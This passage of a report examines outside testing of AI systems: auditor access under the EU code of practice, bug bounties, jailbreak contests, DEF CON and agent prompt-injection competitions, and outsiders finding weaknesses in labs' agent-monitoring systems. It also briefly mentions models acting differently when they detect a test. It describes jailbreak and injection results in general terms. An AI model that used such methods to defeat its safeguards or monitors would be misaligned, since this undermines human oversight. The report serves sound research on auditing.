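Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that testers can't examine a model thoroughly through prompts alone. A tester can show that a failure exists by producing it, but can't try enough prompts to rule one out. The tester also can't examine the model and its filters separately, or rely on the model's own explanation of why it gave an answer.

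Researchers have recommended giving auditors two further kinds of access. Access to a model's internal workings lets auditors search for failures more efficiently and train the model further to check whether its safety training hid abilities instead of removing them. Access to the company's documents and records lets them learn how it built, tested and deployed the system.

| What researchers would receive | What they could find out | Main danger in sharing it |
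|---|---|---|
| Usage and conversation records | How many people encounter a flaw, and which people | Exposure of private lives |
| Incident and enforcement records | What harm the company knew about, and how it responded | Exposure of victims and of people wrongly accused |
| Older model versions | Whether an update fixed a flaw, and whether a published result can be repeated | Renewed access to flaws since fixed |
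| Versions with fewer safeguards | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or a filter is blocking it | Misuse |
| Internal model signals | How the model arrives at an answer, and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test | Theft of the model |
| Training-data information | Whether the model has seen a copyrighted work or the questions in a test | Loss of trade secrets and personal data |

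Usage records would add most to the work outsiders already do, because they could show how many people received the dangerous Swahili answers that Grace is testing for. They would also help because her test accounts may be unrepresentative. A chatbot can draw on what a user has revealed about their health, job or feelings, so someone who has shared such details with it for months may get different answers than a researcher with a new account would.

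Enforcement records would provide evidence in the dispute over chilling effects. If a company disclosed how many accounts it had suspended for red teaming and how many it had restored on appeal, researchers would no longer have to infer the scale of the problem from a few well-known bans. The records still wouldn't include people who were deterred from testing at all.

Developers could provide some of this access without handing over a model. For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published research and interviewed researchers about the access they needed. They proposed a research API that would offer more than a customer's API but keep the weights on the developer's computers. Researchers could see the scores the model uses to choose each word, train the model further, and compare related versions of it. They would also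 have better information about which model they were testing and when it changed.

Developers have since given some invited assessors much deeper access, but no leading company appears to offer a research API of this kind to anyone who meets published conditions. The biggest step towards one is in an EU document about safety testing.

### What the EU's code of practice promises evaluators

The EU AI Act, a 2024 law, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. To help developers comply, experts wrote the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. Marietje Schaake, who had signed the 2024 open letter for a safe harbor, chaired one of the code's working groups.

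Developers that follow this chapter must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to a model after its release. The access covers:

- the most capable version on the market, with regard to the risk in question
- that version's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, if available
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, including its chain of thought where available.

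The developer may provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by releasing the weights. It must publish its criteria for judging applications, which can be stricter for the version with fewer safeguards. It must not train its models on the evaluators' tests without the evaluators' express permission. It does not have to provide access if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, a model that already counts as a safe reference.

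The code also contains a promise that the 2024 campaigners had sought from companies. A developer "will not take any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing their findings. This combines a legal safe harbor with a technical one. In return, evaluators must:

- not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless expressly permitted
- not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in violation of EU law, and limit, keep private and delete any such data they do access
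- not deliberately use their access to do anything that would seriously endanger the public
- not use findings to threaten the developer, its users or others in the supply chain, though disclosure on an agreed timetable doesn't count as a threat
- follow the developer's published vulnerability disclosure procedure.

That procedure must not let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The delay can be longer only if this is "exceptionally necessary", for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, roughly half the usual 90-day wait in software security.

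Separate rules cover outside testing in the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before release. They come close to what Casper and colleagues wanted. Evaluators should get "adequate access", including, as appropriate, the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt), its gradients (which show how small changes would affect its output) and its raw scores for possible next words. They should also get relevant information about training data, enough computing power, and enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and can't find qualified ones. These rules do not repeat the promise against retaliation.

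The protection covers only evaluators whom the developer has admitted, which seriously limits its value to outside researchers. Grace would have to apply, and Reid Southen would have no protection if he opened an account and started testing without being admitted. "Adequate" also doesn't specify a number, so a developer could interpret it as three.

Whether a study qualifies also depends on its subject. Every developer that follows the chapter must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also consider other risks, such as those to public mental health or from discrimination, but can conclude that they aren't systemic for its model. Grace's study of self-harm might therefore qualify at one company and not at another.

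### Who signed, and what has happened since August

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the chapter relevant to outside testers. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't listed, and neither is Midjourney, which had the worst record of banning testers in the 2024 campaign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but they can propose other ways to comply and have made no promise to evaluators about retaliation.

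The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

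Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. These requests give information to the regulator, not to outside researchers. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office also held on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be.

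No public record appears to show how many evaluators have received access under the code since August, or whether any developer has retaliated against one. The AI Office could provide a useful early test by publishing how many applications each signatory has received, accepted and refused. Without those figures, a developer that admits only friendly evaluators would look much the same as one that admits its critics.

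### Proposals in Britain and the United States

In Britain, section 125 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to provide information for research into online safety. The section gives researchers no right to that information until ministers make the regulations.

The British power applies to services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023, which was written mainly for social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom, the communications regulator, explained in 2024 that a chatbot which searches several websites can count as a search service. British researchers could therefore face the same argument about search and conversation as Marta. Ofcom's 2025 report on researcher access set out three options: clarifying existing law, creating new duties enforced by a regulator, or setting up an independent intermediary to manage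 access. An intermediary would suit chat records because it could check a researcher's security once and handle requests to several companies.

American proposals for researcher access, such as the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, have focused on social media. More recent state laws cover AI developers, but the information they require goes mostly to officials. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, which must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

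These reports could reveal a trend, but they don't let researchers choose what to investigate. A rise in crisis referrals might mean that more users are in distress, that the chatbot has become better at detecting distress, or that more people are using the chatbot. Researchers would need the underlying records to tell which.

### Usage studies and donated conversations

Companies already publish some of what outsiders want to know. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues, including OpenAI staff, used automated classifiers to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic without people reading them. Anthropic built a similar tool, Clio, which summarises and groups conversations with Claude so that the company's analysts see patterns rather than individual chats. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had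 conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Outside researchers could not have discovered this with test accounts.

These studies are valuable, and they show that a company can analyse private conversations on a large scale without showing them to researchers. But the company chooses the questions, defines the categories and decides whether to publish. The ChatGPT study left out users who said they were under 18, a reasonable privacy precaution that makes the study useless for Marta. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the suicide estimate by reclassifying the same conversations. Nothing would compel a company to keep publishing a figure that became embarrassing.

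Users can provide evidence that companies don't control. EU data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT users can download their chat history and give it to a researcher. For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao and colleagues collected a million conversations by offering people free use of OpenAI's models if they agreed to share what they typed. Other researchers could read the actual conversations, which no company study allows.

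However, people who donate their chats are rarely typical users. People attracted by a free chatbot may use it differently from subscribers, and people in a mental health crisis may be the least likely to donate. Donated records also show only what the user saw, not which filter was triggered, which experimental version the user was assigned, or whether the company had noticed the problem.

A mandate would be most useful for these missing records and for samples that represent all users. Donations would still be worth collecting as an independent check. If conversations donated by 500 teenagers contained dieting advice that never appeared in OpenAI's official data, Marta would know to ask why. Bekavac and Palmieri similarly used their own record of Instagram and TikTok feeds to find what the platforms' tools had left out.

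### Private conversations

The comparison with social media is weakest on privacy. Most research on social networks concerns posts meant for others to see, whereas people tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and crimes because they think the conversation is private. Removing names is not enough to protect them. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) found personal information in unexpected places in shared chatbot conversations, including almost half of the requests for translation. A user who pastes in someone else's email also exposes the sender, who never agreed to the research.

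Even so, privacy concerns haven't always prevented disclosure. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give The New York Times and other plaintiffs 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations for their copyright lawsuit. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. If lawyers can examine such records under a protective order, it is hard to argue that public health researchers could never do so under stricter conditions. However, the lawsuit is not evidence that users were content with the disclosure.

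For most questions, researchers wouldn't need to read conversations. Marta could define dangerous dieting advice, and OpenAI could use her definition to classify a random sample of conversations and send her counts by age group, with small groups suppressed. To check the classifier, she would need to read a few hundred examples in a secure environment after software had removed personal details. She would control the question, which she can't do in the company's own studies, and far fewer people's conversations would be exposed than if OpenAI transferred the full records. OpenAI would still run the analysis, so an auditor should confirm that it used the right sample and reported every result.

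### Stolen models

Social networks also have trade secrets, but downloading a million posts does not give a researcher a working copy of the network. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model, remove its safeguards and give copies to others.

Even limited access to internal signals can leak part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered a complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the public API. They used information about the scores the models gave to possible next words, which is among the first things outside researchers ask for. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. The recovered layers were a small part of the models, so the result justifies limiting how many scores one account can collect, but not refusing all such access.

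The code of practice requires protections for unreleased weights, including limits on output, strong login security and a restricted list of people and software with access. Evaluators who need gradients or activations can work at the developer's offices or on equipment it controls. Casper and colleagues likewise recommended combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, as other industries do when auditors see confidential material. Working on-site makes evaluators less independent, because the developer can watch what they try. The code partly addresses this by forbidding developers to store or analyse the evaluators' tests before release without permission. After release, developers may analyse the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk.

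### Findings that help attackers

Research on a platform's records usually reveals what has already happened to its users, while research on a model with few safeguards may produce something new, such as usable instructions for a weapon. The DSA's requirement that vetted researchers publish their results free of charge is poorly suited to such research. It was designed to keep publicly valuable findings from being paywalled, and regulators would need to make clear that it doesn't require publishing dangerous outputs or a method for obtaining them.

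The safeguards should therefore depend on the type of access. A researcher counting how often teenagers receive bad dieting advice needs strict privacy controls but poses little danger to anyone else. A researcher testing a model's knowledge of pathogens needs background checks, secure premises and a review of the paper before publication. The code's 30-business-day limit is a sensible starting point for that review, but the developer shouldn't be the only judge of whether an exception is necessary. A government institute with security clearance could decide, since it has less reason to treat embarrassing findings as dangerous.

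Neither EU law covers every service that might need examining. The DSA's top tier depends on the number of users, and the AI Act's strictest duties depend on the model's capabilities. A companion chatbot with five million teenage users, built on another company's model, could fall below both thresholds. Developers of downloadable models may also hold no records of how people use the copies. A data request would then have to go to the company running a chatbot on the model, and there may be nobody to ask if people run the model on their own laptops.

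## What bug bounties and public red-teaming events find

Thousands of outsiders have accepted offers to try to make an AI system fail, though very few can see a company's own records of how its system fails. Most of these offers are bug bounties or public red-teaming events, which differ in what they reward and who sets the scope.

In a bug bounty, the company that owns the system pays for reports of flaws. It decides which kinds of flaw qualify, whether a report demonstrates one, and how much to pay. A public red-teaming event rewards people, usually with points or prizes, for completing tasks in a limited time. The organisers choose the tasks and the judges, although the developers of the target models often help with planning.

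A bug bounty produces a list of flaws but no count of the people who tried and gave up, so the list doesn't show how hard the flaws were to find. Public red-teaming events usually log every attempt, including failures, so their organisers can calculate a success rate. As in any outside test, a confirmed success proves that a flaw exists but doesn't show how common it is.

### Why bounties long excluded harmful outputs

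Bounty rules are based on the assumption that a company can fix each flaw once and pay for it once. In its main bounty, Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw and gives one reward for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause.

Bug bounty rules about duplicate reports are hard to apply to harmful outputs. Suppose two testers use different prompts to get the same racist joke from a chatbot. They may have found two flaws or one. If the cause is how the company trained the model, every racist joke it tells might count as a duplicate.

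Companies have also excluded outputs that they think add little to existing dangers. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools, such as getting the answer to a harmful question when that answer was already online. This test makes sense for instructions that might help a criminal, but it works badly for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, because the danger comes from how the chatbot treats that person and not from any information it reveals. Google also excluded apparent copyright violations, which it handled through a separate channel.

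Twitter made an early exception in 2021. Users had noticed that its software for cropping photo previews seemed to favour white faces, and the company's own researchers had confirmed a modest bias. Twitter then gave outsiders the code and offered $7,000 in prizes for evidence of other harms. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the top prize of $3,500 by showing that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another winner showed that it favoured Latin script over Arabic.

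Twitter's contest was easier to judge than a chatbot contest would be. The software did only one thing, and participants could run it as often as they liked on their own computers. Twitter also risked less, because it had already begun to show most photos uncropped. Still, the contest showed that a company can pay for evidence of bias and score very different reports on a single scale.

### What the large companies pay for

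Among the bug bounties that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run, the public ones mostly pay for reports of security flaws and attacks on AI agents. Rewards for jailbreaks mostly come through programmes that testers must apply to join.

| Programme | What qualifies | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main bounty | Security flaws in infrastructure and code | No general scale in the rules | After written confirmation |
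| Anthropic, Fable 5 jailbreaks | Ways past the model's cybersecurity safeguards | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents and some other routes to harm | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |
| OpenAI, Bio Bounty | A prompt that defeats the safeguards on a set of biology questions | $50,000 | Forbidden by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, AI bounty | Attacks on users' accounts and data, theft of models, some other abuse | $30,000 with bonuses | After reasonable notice, by Google's usual practice |

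Anthropic requires a working demonstration of each vulnerability and may reject theoretical reports written by AI. If a report leads only to a change in documentation, the company may pay $100. Its main bounty excludes jailbreaks, but in mid-2026 it opened a separate HackerOne programme for people who find ways past the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

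OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only through private programmes. In August 2025 it offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten forbidden biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

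Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounties give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI has good reason to keep a successful prompt secret, but much less reason to withhold how many people took part, how long they spent and whether anyone won, since this information wouldn't help an attacker. Its July announcement gave no results from the earlier rounds, so the public has learned very little from the bounties about how well the safeguards work.

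By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The highest standard reward, $20,000, is for a flaw that lets an attacker alter a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as the Gemini app. Bonuses can raise it to $30,000, the top reward given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A flaw that leaks sensitive data from a major product earns up to $15,000. Outsiders have therefore found flaws that Google considered worth fixing, but the number of flaws can't be worked out from the total because one large reward can equal dozens of small ones.

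Google told researchers that a bounty wasn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Grace's study of self-harm answers in Swahili is about content, so she would have little chance of a reward from any of the three companies.

### Anthropic's public test of its safeguards

Anthropic has published much more about its jailbreak bounties than OpenAI has, including a test that its safeguards eventually failed.

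In 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of dangerous topics. The testers were trying to defeat a prototype set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, they had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

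The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks, because one that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. He read the result correctly, since there can be many partial jailbreaks without a universal one, and an attacker may need only one answer. Prioritizing universal jailbreaks is defensible because a technique that works on everything is more dangerous than one that works once, but a company that reports only the strictest measure of failure makes its safeguards look stronger than they are.

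The reward may also have been too small to attract sustained effort. A single $15,000 award spread over 3,000 hours would have come to $5 an hour. Many participants were probably more interested in the challenge than the money, but a criminal group that expected to earn millions from a jailbreak would have had much more reason to persist.

Anthropic then opened a later version to the public. The Decoder (2025) reported that the demonstration would run from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants had to pass eight levels, each with a forbidden question. The safeguards held for five days, according to an unofficial summary also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*. Four of the 339 active participants passed every level, one of them with what Anthropic considered a true universal jailbreak. Jan Leike, one of the company's safety leaders, said the total effort was about 3,700 hours and payments to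 winners totaled $55,000.

Participants in the earlier test found no universal jailbreak in two months, but in the public test a somewhat larger group broke a newer version of the same defence in less than a week. The earlier result was therefore a poor guide to how the newer version would perform, though the public test didn't prove it wrong, because the company had changed the system and the participants were different.

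If *n* independent attempts to jailbreak a model all fail, a statistical rule of thumb puts the true success rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. After 3,000 failures, for example, it is probably below one in 1,000. This limit is less reassuring against real attackers, who don't choose their attempts at random. They learn from each failure and from one another, so their thousandth attempt may be much better than their first. They also need to find a jailbreak only once, because other people can then copy it.

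Still, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test on 10,000 artificial prompts. The comparison is useful because the test used the same prompts with and without the classifiers, but it does not measure how likely a determined person is to get through, as the public test showed a few days later.

Anthropic then raised its rewards, offering up to $25,000 in 2025 for universal jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). It invited participants in the previous programme first. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later system that was red-teamed for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. The system refused only 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. The result is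 encouraging, but testers spent less than half as many hours on this system as the public had spent breaking its predecessor.

### How judges decided what was a flaw in OLMo

Anthropic's judges had a clear target because they had written the forbidden questions in advance. In August 2024, organisers at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, also ran a time-limited bounty, but they took on the harder task of paying for any flaw that participants could demonstrate. Participants tested OLMo, an open language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes what the judges learned.

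Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. They had to show that OLMo behaved in ways that contradicted its model card, a public document describing what a model is for and how well it works. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. Staff from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, which assessed the model's safety, judged whether each reported problem was important, supported by the evidence, and in conflict with the card.

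Reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown one example of a failure that the developers already knew could happen. A single dangerous answer might come from a model that fails once in ten tries or once in 100,000. To show a systematic flaw, participants needed a collection of prompts and answers and an argument that the failures formed a pattern.

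Hackers weren't used to this, so the judges introduced rewards of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. People began mass-producing jailbreaks for $50 each, so the judges stopped paying for single jailbreaks at the end of the first day. One security engineer complained about the original standard and the later change, but kept talking to the judges and learned to assemble better evidence. He won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus, and left with $2,350 in total.

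The small rewards were costly, but McGregor and colleagues thought he would have given up without them. They recommended that companies pay modest amounts for single examples and set limits. This is a better way to handle the large number of jailbreaks than excluding them altogether, though a company with hundreds of millions of users would need far more judges.

The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the cases in which OLMo had behaved well. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data. When outside researchers publish only a few shocking screenshots, readers have no log they can use to check for selective reporting or unsupported arguments.

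The judges also discovered that WildGuard, a separate model meant to block harmful requests, was set up more permissively than the organisers had intended. When it detected a problem, it prompted OLMo to try again and refuse, which didn't guarantee a refusal. Many reports reflected that setting more than any property of OLMo itself.

A policy researcher found a flaw in OLMo's model card, which implied that the model was suitable for all common uses. He showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it false. In response, the developers changed the card to exclude legal advice, but the model could still give the same bad advice. McGregor and colleagues said the change would substantially reduce the chance that responsible users would repeat the mistakes of lawyers who had submitted invented cases to courts. That seems optimistic, because few people read a model card before asking a chatbot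 a question.

If a flaw is defined by what the developer promised, a developer could reduce the number of problems that count as flaws by writing a vaguer model card or a longer list of disclaimers. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account published by a research centre at Georgetown University, confirms that participants had to find problems the card didn't already describe. Judges also need a standard of harm that doesn't depend on the company's description, and enough knowledge of law, medicine or local culture to apply it.

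### Public events at DEF CON, in Singapore and near Washington

The first large public event took place at the same conference a year earlier, in August 2023, when 2,244 people tested eight language models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reported that each person had 50 minutes with a randomly assigned model. The 21 challenges included getting the model to make a mathematical mistake and getting it to reveal credit card details.

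The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, report 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations. Judges reportedly accepted about 15% of the conversations as successes. This shows that people with under an hour each could make leading models of 2023 fail in many ways. CyberScoop concluded at the time that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards.

The 15% figure comes from users who were trying to make the chatbots fail, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot of that period misbehaved in ordinary conversations. It also doesn't show how often a skilled attacker would succeed, since many participants were beginners. It combines wrong sums with leaked card numbers, and adding easier challenges would have raised it without any change in the models. The scoring also affected the figure, because someone with 50 minutes would choose tasks partly for their points.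 According to KQED, participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group.

The organisers tried to attract a more varied group than a company's own red team. Participants included 220 community college students and others from groups with little access to early technology, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. A varied group can find problems that specialists don't think to look for, but people who attend a hacking conference aren't a random sample of chatbot users.

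Companies were also involved in the analysis. Staff from Cohere and Google helped write the report, as did staff from Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that published it. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the team's statement that it worked independently and gave the report to its partners in advance for review. It would have been better if people with no connection to the tested companies had also analysed the data, though the companies' involvement doesn't show that anyone softened the findings.

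In late 2024 Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence organised a challenge to find cultural stereotypes in language models, a problem that English-language events mostly miss. More than 50 specialists from nine Asian countries tested four models, including versions of Claude and Llama, in English and in their own languages, and several hundred other people took part online. Most of the confirmed failures involved regional languages, although the models also produced stereotypes in English.

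This result shows that the models had biases an English-only test would have missed. It is weaker evidence that they were more biased in, say, Thai than in English, unless testers spent similar effort on each language and judges applied the same standard to both. Applying the same standard is particularly difficult because only someone familiar with Thailand can reliably recognise some Thai stereotypes, and a judge of English answers may use a different threshold. Grace could avoid part of this problem by sending matched questions in Swahili and English and having several bilingual judges rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

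In October 2024, a few dozen researchers took part in another exercise with Humane Intelligence, this time at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's standards body, helped run it. Teams tested several AI products, including a version of Llama and a system for generating video avatars, and used NIST's list of AI risks to classify what they found. *WIRED* reported in August 2025 that in two days the teams had identified 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. Some participants found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to be useful.

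NIST did not publish the report on the exercise. People familiar with it told *WIRED* that the agency had withheld several AI documents because it feared a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious the 139 findings were or how much they overlapped. The participants had also tested NIST's guidance for free and found problems that other organisations using it would have wanted to know about.

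### Competitions to make AI agents misbehave

Earlier events mostly tested chatbots, but an agent that can spend money or open files can do harm without writing anything offensive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, held in March and April 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute sponsored it, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

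Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated situations, such as an assistant in a medical office or a shopping agent. The organisers hid the models' names. The agents used imitation tools, so nobody lost real money or data. To succeed, a participant had to make an agent break a specific rule, for example by revealing another patient's records. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded both speed and the number of successes. An AI system first judged each attempt, and British and American government experts could review appeals.

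Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. All 22 models failed repeatedly, and the competition produced successful attacks on every target behaviour. The organisers then selected 4,700 attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. Depending on what they counted, the failure rate could look small or almost total:

| Measure | Result |
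|---|---|
| Successes as a share of all attempts | About 3.4% |
| Successes as a share of user sessions | 12.7% |
| Target behaviours triggered by one selected attack | 20% to 60%, depending on the model |
| Target behaviours triggered within ten selected attacks | Nearly 100% for most models |

These figures are all correct, but they count different things. The first includes the failed attempts through which people learned what worked. The second treats a session, which may contain several attempts, as one unit. The last two start with attacks that had already succeeded, so they leave out the work of finding them. A company choosing an agent to handle customers' payments should care most about the last figure, because a thief can reuse a successful attack. None of the figures measures how often an agent breaks its rules when a customer is making an ordinary purchase.

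The incentives and judging also affected the rates. Competitors had reason to appeal when the AI judge rejected an attempt, but not when it wrongly accepted one, so the remaining errors probably made the models look somewhat worse. The organisers used a stricter judge to select attacks for the later tests. They also warned that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be too high because it joined late in the competition, after participants had had weeks to practise.

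Some comparisons within the competition are more reliable than the overall rate. Attacks hidden in material that an agent read, such as a web page or an email, succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% when participants typed to the agent directly. This comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of attack didn't always have the same goals. Hidden attacks are especially worrying because the victim may do nothing unusual. A model's general ability had little relationship to its resistance to attack in the competition. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rankings are out of date.

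In September 2025, HackerOne and Hack The Box, a company that trains security workers, ran a smaller contest with ten days of puzzles. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the 504 people who registered took part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only 34% solved the last of the 11 tasks, which had several layers of defence.

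This suggests that layered defences stop many people who can beat simple ones. The share of attackers they stop may be less than two-thirds, because some players may have run out of time or lost interest before the final puzzle. Bozdemir and colleagues also found that players did better at manipulating a model's output (about 82.5%) than at extracting protected data (about 74.6%), and suggested that manipulation was easier. With only 11 puzzles, the gap could just as well reflect how hard the designers made particular ones.

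### What companies fixed afterwards

Finding a flaw helps users only if somebody fixes it or warns them. After the 2023 event at DEF CON, the White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) expected the data to show researchers how well the companies' safeguards had worked. But a success rate from one weekend can't show whether a company later corrected the problem. To find out, someone would have to repeat the tests on the updated system and check that the fix hadn't made it refuse harmless requests.

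In June 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually detailed account of one such fix, though the fix came from neither a bounty nor an event. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Their report led to that month's US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

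Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The researchers had proved that the safeguards had a gap, but the outputs they obtained gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. The government restricted two models worldwide before anyone published that comparison.

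Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the classifier would also interrupt more harmless programming work. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and gives little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one. Because Anthropic reported the drawback as well as the benefit, outsiders can more easily judge whether the fix was worthwhile.

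The episode also led Anthropic to draft a scale for rating how serious a cybersecurity jailbreak is, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Judges consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores 0, whatever its other features.

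Under this scale, the same output can score differently at different times. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could detect the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every security scanner can find it. The scale is a reasonable way to rank help for hackers, and it could spare companies and governments another hurried decision. But it doesn't help people who study bias or bad medical advice.

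Even ordinary security reports can wait a long time for a fix. In November 2026, researchers at Alt Security, a cybersecurity company, disclosed flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that developers had fixed the five flaws the researchers had made public, but many of the dozens reported privately still had no fix. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or the researchers may have waited for the fixes before naming the flaws, as most disclosure policies require.

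## How independent outside evidence is

A hundred testers who all look in the same places may find little more than ten would. The value of outside testing therefore depends on how much the testers differ from the company's staff, from official testers and from one another.

The strongest argument for uncoordinated outsiders is that they don't share the blind spots of the people who normally test AI systems. It has four premises:

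1. Companies' own teams and official testers miss some flaws, and tend to miss the same ones.
2. Outsiders who choose their own questions and methods miss different ones.
3. Outsiders can detect some of the flaws that insiders miss, even with the limited access they have.
4. Outsiders can tell the public, or somebody able to act, what they found.

If all four are true, uncoordinated outsiders will reveal flaws that more official testers would probably leave hidden.

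### What insiders miss

The best evidence that company teams miss things comes from outsiders whom the companies let in. In early 2026 a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. Later that year a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's equivalent and also found new weaknesses. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that no single team could explore every useful idea for an evaluation, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

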